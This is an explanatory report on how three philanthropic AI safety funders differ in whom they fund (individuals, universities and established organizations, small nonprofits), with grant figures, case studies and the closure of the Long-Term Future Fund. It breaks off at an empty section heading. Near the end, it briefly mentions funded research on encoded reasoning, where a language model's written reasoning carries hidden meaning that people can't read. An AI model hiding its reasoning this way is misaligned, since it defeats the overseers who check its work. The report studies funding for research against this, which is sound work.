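# Individuals, institutions or small nonprofits: whom AI safety funders support and how that shapes research

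## The funders, their recipients and the size of their grants

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. AI companies and governments fund some of it, and philanthropy funds much of the rest. Three philanthropic funders became known for supporting different kinds of recipient: the Long-Term Future Fund for individuals, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for universities and established organizations, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for small nonprofits. This difference may affect which research gets done, because an independent researcher, a professor and a ten-person nonprofit could well use the same money to work on different problems.

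Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest of the three. It began funding AI safety in 2015. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures is still its largest source of money, although other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed across all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Paid staff decide which grants to make. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026).

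The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund" in *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*. It organizes the applications and their evaluation, and donors then decide where to give. In each round, a panel of evaluators ("recommenders") rates the applicants, and software turns the ratings into amounts that the donor can adjust. SFF's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, as Hsu notes in *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*. The first round, at the end of 2019, distributed $2.01 million, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Moskovitz, whose fortune also helps fund Coefficient Giving, joined Tallinn as a second donor in 2026 and is providing $29 million of the $63 million in that year's main round.

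The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled gifts from many donors. It started in 2017 at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and it closed in August 2026. Part-time managers chose the grants, and most of them spent most of their working time doing the kind of work they funded, such as technical research, policy or running organizations. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund used part-time managers because they doubted that full-time grantmakers stay close enough to the work to judge it well.

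Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a charitable funding platform, lists thirteen funders in its November edition. The three funders above account for nearly four-fifths of the money it records for 2025, and almost all of that share came from Coefficient Giving. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, moved about $60 million to AI safety in 2025, and the digest forecasts $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026.

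### Kinds of recipient and routes for the money

Recipient type here means the kind of person or body that does the funded work. Nearly all recipients fall into five types, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes all five. It recommends $230,000 for research by David Lorell, an individual. The second type is a university group, meaning a laboratory or center inside a university, such as Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell, with a recommended $170,000. The third is a small or new nonprofit with few staff and little money in reserve, such as Catalyze Impact, with $74,000. The fourth is an established organization with permanent staff, its own management and several sources of income, such as the research institute RAND, whose Technology and Security Policy Center was recommended for $1.02 million. The fifth is a company, such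 as Ulyssean PBC, with $186,000.

The line between a small nonprofit and an established organization is the hardest to draw, partly because recipients move from one to the other. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the program that became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), for $250,000, in 2019, when it was a side project of some students. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. A recipient's type at the time of the grant is the one that matters, so today's well-known grantees are a bad guide to what a funder was backing then.

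Many recipients have no charity status and often rely on a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for them. AI Safety Camp, a program in which newcomers try out research in teams, received a recommendation of $200,000 in 2025, with Ashgro, Inc. as the receiving charity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can recommend money to an individual only if they have such a sponsor, so the charity named beside Lorell's research is Lightcone Infrastructure. Anyone who sorts grants by payee will count Lorell as a nonprofit. This error is easy to make with any funder that pays through sponsors, and it makes individual recipients look rarer than they are.

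Regranting, in which a funder passes money to another body that picks the final recipients, causes a similar problem. The payout report *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, records that LTFF had received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF. LTFF's managers then decided who would get it. Manifund instead gives budgets to individual regrantors. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants made by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total, or about $15,000 each. Coefficient Giving also does some regranting. In September 2026 it handed its career-transition funding program to BlueDot Impact, a training organization, along with a grant to support it. The grant goes to an organization, but much of the money will presumably end up with individuals.

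Funders also differ in how tightly they restrict their grants. A grant may be general support, which the recipient can spend as it sees fit, or it may be tied to a specific project. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, lists both kinds from Coefficient Giving on its donor page, *Support Us*: $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centers, and $22.7 million in general support that October. SFF labeled all of its 2025 recommendations "general support", though many were for one named project inside a larger organization.

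A request for proposals (RFP) is a public call for applications on topics the funder has chosen. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy published one for technical AI safety research, with a list of priority directions. The RFP helped increase its technical safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when it made more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's annual letter. An RFP limits the subject of the research but leaves open who will receive the money. With general support, the funder chooses an organization and lets it decide what to work on.

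### How much money, in how many grants

The table gives Manifund's figures for 2025, with a row for LTFF's entire history because that fund gave less than usual in 2025. Through 2024, LTFF had given $5–6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants. Each mean is the unrounded total divided by the number of grants.

| Funder and period | Total | Grants | Mean grant | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
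| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $409 million | 232 | $1.8 million | 75 |
| SFF, 2025 | $35 million | 88 | $390,000 | 10 |
| LTFF, 2025 | $1.2 million | 20 | $58,000 | about 1 |
| LTFF, 2017–2026 | just under $35 million | 820+ | $43,000 | – |

Coefficient Giving's mean grant is about forty times LTFF's lifetime mean, and SFF's is about nine times LTFF's. The staff column shows rough figures for 2026. Coefficient Giving's 75 is Manifund's estimate and includes a share of the staff in operations, communications and partnerships. SFF's ten excludes its recommenders, of whom there were twelve in 2025. LTFF's staff were all part-time and added up to about one full-time post, according to an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

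The totals also measure slightly different things. Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025, $351 million, covers technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people, running events and other ways of enlarging the pool of researchers). Manifund reached $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists, $324 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85 million from the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund. The $351 million is larger than the first list, so the public lists evidently leave some grants out. The GCR Opportunities total for 2025 also fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in the autumn of 2026, apparently because the funder re-dated or reclassified some grants. On either figure, Coefficient Giving gave at least ten times as much as SFF.

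Only about 86% of SFF's $34.3 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, and the rest went to biosecurity and other causes. The total also includes $9.7 million in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. LTFF had a broad remit to protect the long-term future, but in its last years it mostly funded work on AI risk.

The mean is also a poor guide to the typical grant when a few grants are very large. In SFF's 2025 round, the mean recommendation was $390,000 but the median was about $240,000, and 61 of the 88 recommendations fell below the mean. Eight recommendations of $1 million or more made up a third of the total, the largest being $2.04 million for the AI Futures Project.

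The skew at Coefficient Giving is probably much greater, since its grants range from $12,000 to $160 million. The largest went in 2026 to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and is more than four times the total LTFF gave away in nine years. If Coefficient Giving had made that grant in 2025, its mean grant for the year would have been $2.4 million instead of $1.8 million.

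Coefficient Giving reports $157 million for technical safety in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000 each. That is under half the overall mean of $1.8 million, and probably closer to what a research team applying to the funder would have received. The public list for the whole Navigating Transformative AI Fund has only 189 grants, fewer than Coefficient Giving reports for technical safety alone. If the grants missing from the list are mostly small, the true mean is lower than the table suggests.

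Grant size also depends on duration. Coefficient Giving's recent $68 million renewal for Epoch AI covers three years, so comparing the total with a one-year grant would make the renewal's annual value look three times as large as it is.

### What the funders believe, and what recipient type might explain

All three funders have treated advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, with different emphases. Coefficient Giving's leaders think that AI capable of transforming the world may arrive within a few years, though they say they are uncertain. The CEO's letter describes a diversified approach with no single theory of how to make AI go well. In *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI*, Rosenfeld (2026), the deputy director for catastrophic risks, explained to family and friends why the current trajectory is worrying. SFF's application page quotes the public statement,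 signed by heads of AI companies and others, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Tallinn's own list of priorities goes further and includes restricting AI through speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. LTFF gave special attention to catastrophic risks from AI and biology, according to the EA Forum's *Long-Term Future Fund* entry, and otherwise left much to its managers' judgment.

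So the funders differ in what they believe and also in whom they pay. If their grants support different research, either difference could be the cause.

The type of recipient may itself shape research. A professor has students who need publishable results, an independent researcher may need a renewal within the year, and an organization with forty employees needs projects that keep them all occupied. Two funders with the same beliefs would then get different research if one funded professors and the other funded independent researchers. Beliefs vary less within a single funder's portfolio, so the effect should be visible there as a difference in subject between its grants to universities and its grants to individuals.

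Alternatively, the type of recipient may merely reflect the funder's beliefs about which research is useful. A funder who thinks that large experiments on current models are the most useful work will look for organizations with the engineers and computing power to run them. One who thinks that the field's main approaches are mistaken will look for people outside its main institutions. If such beliefs determine both the research and the recipient, moving the same project from a nonprofit to a university would change little, and two funders' grants to the same type of recipient should still differ in subject.

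Funders may also divide the work, each leaving to the others the grants they are better placed to make. LTFF's closing announcement hints at this. It says that few others made AI safety grants in 2017, but that other funders have since set up high-volume programs, including some for career transitions, which had been a natural area for a fund that paid individuals. If funders do divide the work, one funder's mix of recipients should change when another enters or leaves, even if nobody's beliefs have changed. A strict division would also leave few recipients in common, but funders do share some. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the research nonprofit FAR.AI secured that amount in commitments in 2025, with Coefficient Giving and SFF among its principal supporters.

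## The case for funding individuals: the Long-Term Future Fund

LTFF's managers made the case for small grants to individuals in their grant reports and appeals to donors. The fullest version is *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, which one of them published in late 2024. The manager calculated that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years of work at typical stipends of about $100,000 a year. That might mean five to ten people training or changing careers, plus two to five full-time independent researchers. The manager thought this was about the smallest scale at which such a fund could serve its purpose.

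Few other funders supported such people. According to the same essay, most large funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and others accepted applications only at certain times or wanted an extensive track record. In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker estimated that only about 10% of LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy.

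The managers also wanted some safety researchers to work outside the AI companies, since people who hope for a job at a company may hesitate to criticize it. LTFF's own independence had limits. It reported in an August 2023 fundraising post that about 40% of its money had come from Open Philanthropy, which was then replacing its direct grants with a temporary offer to add $2 to every $1 that others donated.

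Daniel Eth, a guest manager at LTFF, argued that funding newcomers can have a large upside, while a failure will probably waste little money and effort. Eth gave this reasoning in *May 2021* (2021), a grant report from EA Funds, which ran LTFF, when recommending $135,000 for a young legal research group. The same report includes $3,273 for David Reber to build a demonstration of a cautious AI agent with Michael Cohen, a doctoral candidate at Oxford. Within months Reber had left the project, and LTFF paid James Bernardi $28,320 to take over.

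Eth's argument applies only to projects without a large downside, and in AI research these can be hard to identify. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a $40,000 grant to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid, who wanted to turn their work on steering language models into an academic publication. Better steering might make models safer, but it might also make them more profitable and speed up their development. Zhang thought the grant was right but admitted that the managers often found such cases difficult.

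The managers expected a few exceptional successes to justify the whole portfolio, so they leaned toward funding a project when one of them was very excited and the rest were neutral. They thought a grant everyone finds acceptable is less likely to be exceptional. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a small nonprofit that maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety, received $99,330 even though two of the managers who examined it closely were unconvinced.

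Some managers also thought that independent researchers would take on problems that universities avoid. Oliver Habryka recommended $80,000 for Alex Flint's work on concepts such as agency and optimization, partly because he thought the field might otherwise drift toward easier problems, which bring prestige faster. Tegan McCaslin compared biological evolution with machine learning using very little data, and Eth thought many academics would dismiss such work as too speculative. If Habryka and Eth were right, paying people outside universities changes which research gets done, though their remarks show that they already valued these topics.

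### From application to payment

Anyone could apply through an online form. LTFF held three rounds a year until 2021, when Asya Bergal, then its chair, began accepting applications at any time. As outgoing chair, she guessed in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that this change had considerably increased the fund's impact, because it attracted proposals that other funders had no access to. The change also attracted many more applications. LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants in 2020. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, averaging $34,600.

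Each application to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) went to one manager, the "principal investigator", who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could also score it. LTFF made the grant if the average score passed a threshold, which had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5 and was 2.9 in August 2023. The scores were precise only near the threshold, since managers didn't need to distinguish a good application from an excellent one if both would pass. In comments on a 2023 LTFF grant report, a manager guessed that colleagues explicitly estimated cost-effectiveness for 5–20% of grants.

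The managers generally worked three to ten hours a week for the fund. In 2023 Bergal also worked at Open Philanthropy, Habryka ran the company behind the discussion forum LessWrong, and Linchuan Zhang was a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities. Together the managers made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff.

From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund accepted 37% of all applications, or half of those that passed a first screening (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). It paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants. Most of a typical grant was a stipend for living costs while the recipient worked or studied. The managers sometimes paid in installments. Josh Jacobson, who was researching ways to protect people's safety and productivity, would get the second half of his $106,000 grant only after a satisfactory report at six months. Other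 grants, such as the $121,575 for Robert Miles to make videos about AI safety, went through a fiscal sponsor.

### One month's grants, by recipient type

In July 2021 LTFF made grants totalling $982,469 to 18 recipients. The mean was about $55,000 and the median about $28,000. The table sorts the grants using Bergal and colleagues' descriptions.

| Recipient | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
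| Individuals, for work or study at a university | 7 | $383,065 | 39% |
| Other individuals | 6 | $182,710 | 19% |
| Organizations | 4 | $216,694 | 22% |
| Research team drawn from several institutions | 1 | $200,000 | 20% |

Individuals received 13 of the 18 grants and 58% of the money, so LTFF deserved its reputation that month. But most of the money for individuals went to people at universities. Nick Hay received $150,000 to be a visiting scholar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, Aryeh Englander $100,000 to go part-time at a Johns Hopkins laboratory and do a PhD, and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov $85,530 to be more productive during a PhD at Cambridge. Only Flint and Joe Collman received grants for independent research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), together worth $115,000, or about 12% of the total.

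Two of the four grants to organizations essentially paid one person each. One covered six months' salary for JJ Hepburn, who advised newcomers to the field, and was meant to support Hepburn whatever happened to the organization. The other paid an undergraduate's wages at a group that studies food supply after disasters. Counting both as grants to individuals would raise the individual share from 58% to 60%. The largest grant to an organization, $177,000, helped the Centre for the Governance of AI leave the University of Oxford and become a nonprofit.

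Adam Gleave, one of LTFF's managers, often hesitated to fund PhDs because the best candidates can usually get money elsewhere, so LTFF's applicants are disproportionately people whom other funders have rejected. In May 2021 he made an exception for Amon Elders, who received $250,000. Elders had five PhD offers but was ineligible for most British funding after Brexit.

Gleave was more in favor of topping up the stipends of students already in a program. Gleave estimated that an extra $20,000 a year might free up two to eight more hours of productive work a week, at a cost of $50 to $200 an hour. Gleave would gladly pay for a typical junior safety researcher's time at $50 an hour but would lean against it at $200. Such a grant may help a student do more work, but it doesn't change the student's supervisor or department, and probably doesn't change their research subject.

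### John Wentworth's grant

Wentworth, an independent researcher, is closer to the kind of recipient LTFF was known for. In May 2021 the fund gave him $35,000 to develop tools for testing the "natural abstraction hypothesis", and he later received money through SFF as well. The hypothesis is that the world is structured so that very different minds, including trained AI systems, summarize it with much the same concepts humans use. If so, an AI might learn something close to human concepts, perhaps including human values, without anyone specifying them, and alignment would be easier than many researchers fear.

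Evan Hubinger, the manager who wrote up the grant, expected the work to help researchers understand what happens inside AI models. Hubinger also thought that whether the hypothesis was true mattered for the field's strategy, but doubted that Wentworth's results would do much to settle the question. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which specializes in this kind of theory, thought highly of Wentworth's work. Four of the six managers gave the application the maximum score, one gave a lower score and one did not vote.

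Hubinger would have supported Wentworth even without being excited by the project. Researchers who have done good work, Hubinger argued, should have "a sort of tenure" so that they can pursue ideas that others find unpromising. This lets researchers choose their subjects, much as general support does for an organization. University tenure lasts for decades, but LTFF seldom paid for more than a year at a time, so anyone living on its grants still had to satisfy the fund's managers at the next renewal.

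### What the last dollar bought

In an August 2023 post, LTFF ranked six months of applications by score and showed what it would fund as its budget grew. This helps donors see what one more dollar would do, which they can't learn from the average grant. The examples below blend real applications to protect applicants' privacy.

| Money for six months | Score needed | A grant that this budget would add |
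|---|---|---|
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to spend a year on a new way of interpreting language models |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher for nine months |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to move into theory after an earlier training grant brought no substantial results |
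| $10 million | below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think especially useful |

In the same post, Zhang described a typical borderline applicant as a new graduate of a top university who wants to do independent research and shows some signs of ability, but nothing exceptional. Often a mentor likes the proposal but the fund's managers do not. Zhang thought such an applicant would score just above 2.0, which was enough for a grant before November 2022 but not afterward. The fund's marginal grants therefore tended to pay for a chance that someone would turn out to be good at research, more than for any particular result.

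A later post by the Long-Term Future Fund lists nine fictionalized grant applications that fell just above or just below its bar for funding. The smallest is $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs, and the largest is $175,000 for three years of a PhD. Only one is for an organization. Most of the applicants had already published research or run successful projects, which suggests they were stronger than the borderline applicants of 2023. But the fund wrote the list to attract donations, so it had an incentive to pick good examples.

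LTFF's grantmaking also depended on what other funders supported. By 2024 it had become more selective about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because others were now funding and hiring in that area. It was also making fewer grants to people just starting a career change, since BlueDot Impact's courses and the MATS program now served many of them. More of its money went to people in mid-career and to researchers with some training. More than two-thirds of a typical MATS cohort applied to LTFF to continue their work. These shifts could have happened without any change in the managers' views on AI risk, so they are good evidence that funders were dividing the work among themselves.

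### Objections and outcomes

LTFF's managers worried that independent researchers lacked supervision. Gleave set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive alone. The fund gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year, partly because Shimi had a PhD, was looking for a permanent position and had an hour of mentoring a week from Hubinger. When McCaslin applied for a third grant, Eth warned that people who work independently for years can drift away from what the field needs, that they get little feedback, and that even good work may go unread because no organization circulates it. Eth suggested that McCaslin post unfinished work more widely, and the fund approved the $80,401 grant.

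In 2023 the managers compared independent research with a master's degree when they gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 for tuition at Stanford. They thought the degree carried less personal risk, since a university offers more social support and protection for mental health, but that a researcher continuing from MATS might get more relevant mentorship. The fund specialized in individuals, yet the 2024 essay conceded that the experience of being a grantee "can often be quite poor" and predicted that trainees would gain a lot from an organization with mentors.

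Stipends were also short and renewals uncertain. LTFF's median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but its all-time mean was 54 days. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation had been a major donor in the field, collapsed in late 2022. Philanthropic money then became scarce, and LTFF raised its funding threshold several times. An application scoring 2.6 would have been funded in July 2023 but rejected a month later. University and nonprofit employees have some protection from such swings because their employers usually have reserves or other income.

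Critics in the 2023 question session said the fund was failing at the basics, since its website still promised an answer within eight weeks. Zhang largely agreed. Another manager replied that the number of grants had grown about fivefold in a year or two, and Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, said he had heard similar complaints about every comparable funder. In reflections on the fund, Bergal blamed much of the problem on its structure, because people with demanding jobs elsewhere could not be counted on to keep regular hours or track deadlines.

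Lack of time also weakened the checks on quality. In early 2019 the managers chose 21 grantees through independent votes and group discussion, according to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019). By 2023 one manager evaluated most applications and the chair gave them a quick second look. Commenting on Bergal's post, a former manager wrote that overworked evaluators had relied on their personal networks, which favored applicants they already knew. On this account, LTFF also favored individuals partly because new organizations with large budgets took longer to assess. The former manager wanted to hire people with more time and less expertise, but Bergal had found that weaker evaluators created more work for the chair and expected them to choose worse grants.

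The managers did little systematic follow-up and often judged a grantee's results only when the person applied again. Reviewing Collman's third application in 2021, Gleave praised the discovery of a new problem with debate, a proposed method of supervising AI systems by having them argue against each other, but was uneasy that several years of funding had produced so little finished work. Collman still received $35,000, with a warning that concrete output would count for more in the next application.

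The most useful outside evidence is Sempere's (2021) *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which reviewed 23 grants worth $803,650 at least two years after the fund made them. Sempere judged that six were more successful than expected, five were about as successful as expected, three fell short of hopes and three failed, and found very little information about the other six. So 48% of the grants, with 41% of the money, met or beat expectations. The six grants with little information received 36% of the money, enough to change the result considerably in either direction.

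Sempere's review was quick and relied mostly on searches of Google and two forums. It left out five further grants because of a possible conflict of interest. Some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have unpublished or hard-to-find work. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. If that holds generally, LTFF's safest grants were to people who had started without its help, which is in tension with the argument for giving people their first chance.

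Later reports contain some clear successes. Joshua Clymer used $1,500 of computing power to help produce a published test, which found that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks often didn't do so on hard ones. Mukobi published several papers and got into four of six PhD programs. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views before a $39,000 grant in 2019 and 107,000 in the two years after it. By 2024, though, Miles had released almost no new videos for a year.

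The most important example in the case for independent research is disputed. LTFF funded several independent researchers, including Logan Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret. Zhang ranked this research, along with similar work at the AI company Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023, and believed that Anthropic later hired some of the grantees. A senior researcher strongly objected that Anthropic's version was far more valuable because only it gave others enough evidence to build on. If that is correct, the independent researchers chose the right problem but lacked the means to show convincing results.

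Bergal's list of "great" grants includes MATS, the forecasting company Manifold Markets and David Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge, for which LTFF had approved up to $200,000. Several of these were early-stage organizations or university groups, so the list is better evidence for making small early grants than for funding independent research as a career. Bergal chose the examples, and neither this list nor Sempere's review compares grantees with similar applicants whom the fund rejected.

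### The closure and the Transformative AI Fund

LTFF closed in August 2026 because its managers wanted to do other work. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh wrote that this work felt more valuable than direct grantmaking, and that some of Parikh's favorite grants, including ones to individuals, were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. The managers did not pass the name on to a new team because they thought LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people and a new team should earn its own reputation.

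The fund still had about $3.7 million, three times what it had given away in 2025, so it did not close for lack of money. The managers kept control of about $2.8 million to spend on existing applications and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. Habryka had recently founded this platform, where several donors share applications and evaluators, and it waived its fees on LTFF's money. A reader commented that fees were less of a worry than the likelihood that evaluators in such a small field would be assessing friends and former colleagues.

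The remaining $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which EA Funds opened at the same time for early-stage projects. TAIF keeps LTFF's open application form and still funds individuals, but its announcement emphasizes starting organizations more. EA Funds expects far more philanthropic money to arrive soon and thinks the field has too few organizations to use it. It argues that training programs are already common, while a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens.

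TAIF's grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The launch announcement rules out grants above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. LTFF relied on part-time managers, but TAIF has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and was hiring a full-time grantmaker when it opened. Full-time staff should help with slow responses and limited follow-up.

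EA Funds promised quarterly reports on TAIF's grants and response times, with the first due before the end of 2026. None had appeared by early December. Giving What We Can, which evaluated LTFF in 2023, says on its *Effective Altruism Funds* page that its favorable view of the fund does not carry over to the new team. It expects to evaluate TAIF in early 2027, once there are grants to review.

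## The case for funding universities and established organizations: Coefficient Giving

LTFF's managers worried that people who work alone get too little supervision and feedback, and the fund's short grants gave those people little security. Universities and established research organizations offer more supervision, feedback and security. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave most of its AI safety money to them.

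Open Philanthropy set out its early reasons when explaining a 2016 grant of $5,555,550 to the University of California, Berkeley. The money launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. Open Philanthropy thought a center would help researchers learn about AI safety and lead some to make a career of it. It also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would establish the subject as part of mainstream machine learning. It was studying how earlier philanthropists had built new fields, and had the impression that the successful ones very often funded academic centers.

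A large part of this argument is that universities train new researchers. A professor supervises several doctoral students at once, and some of them go on to supervise students of their own, whereas a stipend for an independent researcher supports only that person. Professors also have to persuade reviewers and colleagues outside the field who may doubt that advanced AI is dangerous at all. This scrutiny is useful because the field is so small that evaluators often know the applicants.

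Institutions can also buy and run equipment that individuals can't. In May 2025 Berkeley received $2.6 million for computing resources for AI safety research, according to Good Ventures' *Grants Database*. Institutions can spend large sums, too. Russell estimated that CHAI could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. At LTFF's average grant of $43,000, it would take more than 23,000 grants to give away $1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

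### From CHAI to FAR.AI

The funder's largest commitments to institutions have lasted several years.

| Recipient and date | Amount | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, August 2016 | $5.6 million | 5 | $1.1 million |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, January 2019 | $55 million | 5 | $11 million |
| CHAI renewal, 2021 | $12.0 million | 5 | $2.4 million |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, August 2021 | $38.9 million | 3 | $13.0 million |
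| FAR.AI, September 2025 | $28.7 million | 3 | $9.6 million |

Russell already had some funding in 2016, including about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of it was committed, and he did not plan to announce a center without much more funding. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to provide a substantial sum soon, and it thought long-term support would help Russell recruit. It forecast a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Open Philanthropy said the 2021 renewal was meant to expand both research and student training.

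The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University that advises policymakers on AI and other technologies. Open Philanthropy argued in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that governments would face more and more decisions about AI and that their advisers cared too much about technological superiority. Superiority does nothing to prevent accidents, and racing to achieve it could make them more likely.

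The founding team was a large part of the case for the grant. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and his colleagues came from the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and the federal courts. Open Philanthropy had asked defense and intelligence leaders about Matheny and concluded that they found him credible. An independent researcher could write an equally good paper on AI and national security but would struggle to get the same attention. The grant was large partly because a new center needs a long commitment to get started.

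Open Philanthropy listed the risks that it might be too early to give useful advice about advanced AI and that CSET might provoke premature regulation by drawing attention to the subject. The grant also depended heavily on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for a White House post in 2021, but an institution can outlast its founder in a way that a grant to an individual can't. Open Philanthropy committed another $38.9 million that August, by which time CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports.

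CHAI and CSET were both new when they received their first grants, and were established only in that they belonged to established universities and had senior people in charge. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022 outside any university, was also young. Within three years it had about 15 researchers. Its $28,675,000 grant was for a larger technical team, an internship and fellowship program, and a new governance team, according to the funder's description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. FAR.AI said in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it planned to have more than 30 researchers within a year and to take at least 20 fellows annually. It was therefore taking on some of the training that Open Philanthropy had wanted from CHAI.

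### The 2025 call for technical research

Open Philanthropy used to find most of its grantees through its own searching and networking. In 2023 it told potential applicants that it would "almost never fund unsolicited proposals", although it ran several special programs that people could apply to. This system favors people who are already visible because of their institutions.

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy gave lesser-known researchers a way to seek funding for technical safety work. Its request for proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), covered 21 research areas, ranking some above others, and welcomed people who had barely thought about these topics. Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough.

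Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, due by April 15, 2025. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks and asked the strongest applicants for a full proposal covering their research plans, organization, timeline and budget. This and a short video call would usually be enough for a small grant, but staff wanted to discuss their main concerns further before making a larger one. They aimed to decide within about two months of the application, with legal checks to follow before payment. Open Philanthropy also treated the call as an experiment to gauge demand, and encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant.

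Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, so the usual minimum was already above LTFF's average. They came in five forms.

| Form of grant | What it paid for |
|---|---|
| Research expenses | Access to AI models, cloud computing, data from human workers and similar costs |
| Discrete project | Salaries and expenses for one project, usually lasting six months to two years |
| Academic start-up package | A new laboratory, for a new professor or someone seeking a faculty job |
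| Existing research nonprofit | General support |
| New research nonprofit | A new organization, or a new team inside an existing one |

The start-up package is an unusual tool for a safety funder. A university normally gives new professors some money to set up a laboratory, and a funder that adds to this money can influence the laboratory's research early on. Applicants could request the package while still deciding between a university and industry. Founders of new nonprofits faced more checks and a higher standard than other applicants. Independent researchers could apply for a project grant, but Open Philanthropy directed individuals who wanted to build a career in the field to a separate program.

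It is unclear how much the RFP paid out. In 2025 the technical safety team gave away nearly four times the call's planned budget, but it also made grants outside the call. A few awards are traceable. Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science, won two grants through the call, according to a university notice reproduced in Granted AI's *AI safety research attracts funding from Open Philanthropy* (2025). The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports that Poupart, of Waterloo, and Ganapathi, of Carleton, received $412,500 over two years to make AI agents more reliable, though perhaps not through the same call.

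Other awards closely match the RFP's topics, one of which was encoded reasoning, where a language model's written reasoning carries a hidden meaning that people can't read. In June 2025, about two months after the deadline, the University of Maryland received $218,000 to study it, and Meridian, a small nonprofit in Cambridge, England, received $244,614 for work on avoiding it. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists both grants. If both came through the RFP, as seems likely, the funder chose the subject and gave similar sums to two different types of recipient. That fits the view that a funder's beliefs matter more than recipient type, although two grants are too few to establish it.

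### Who received the money in early 2025

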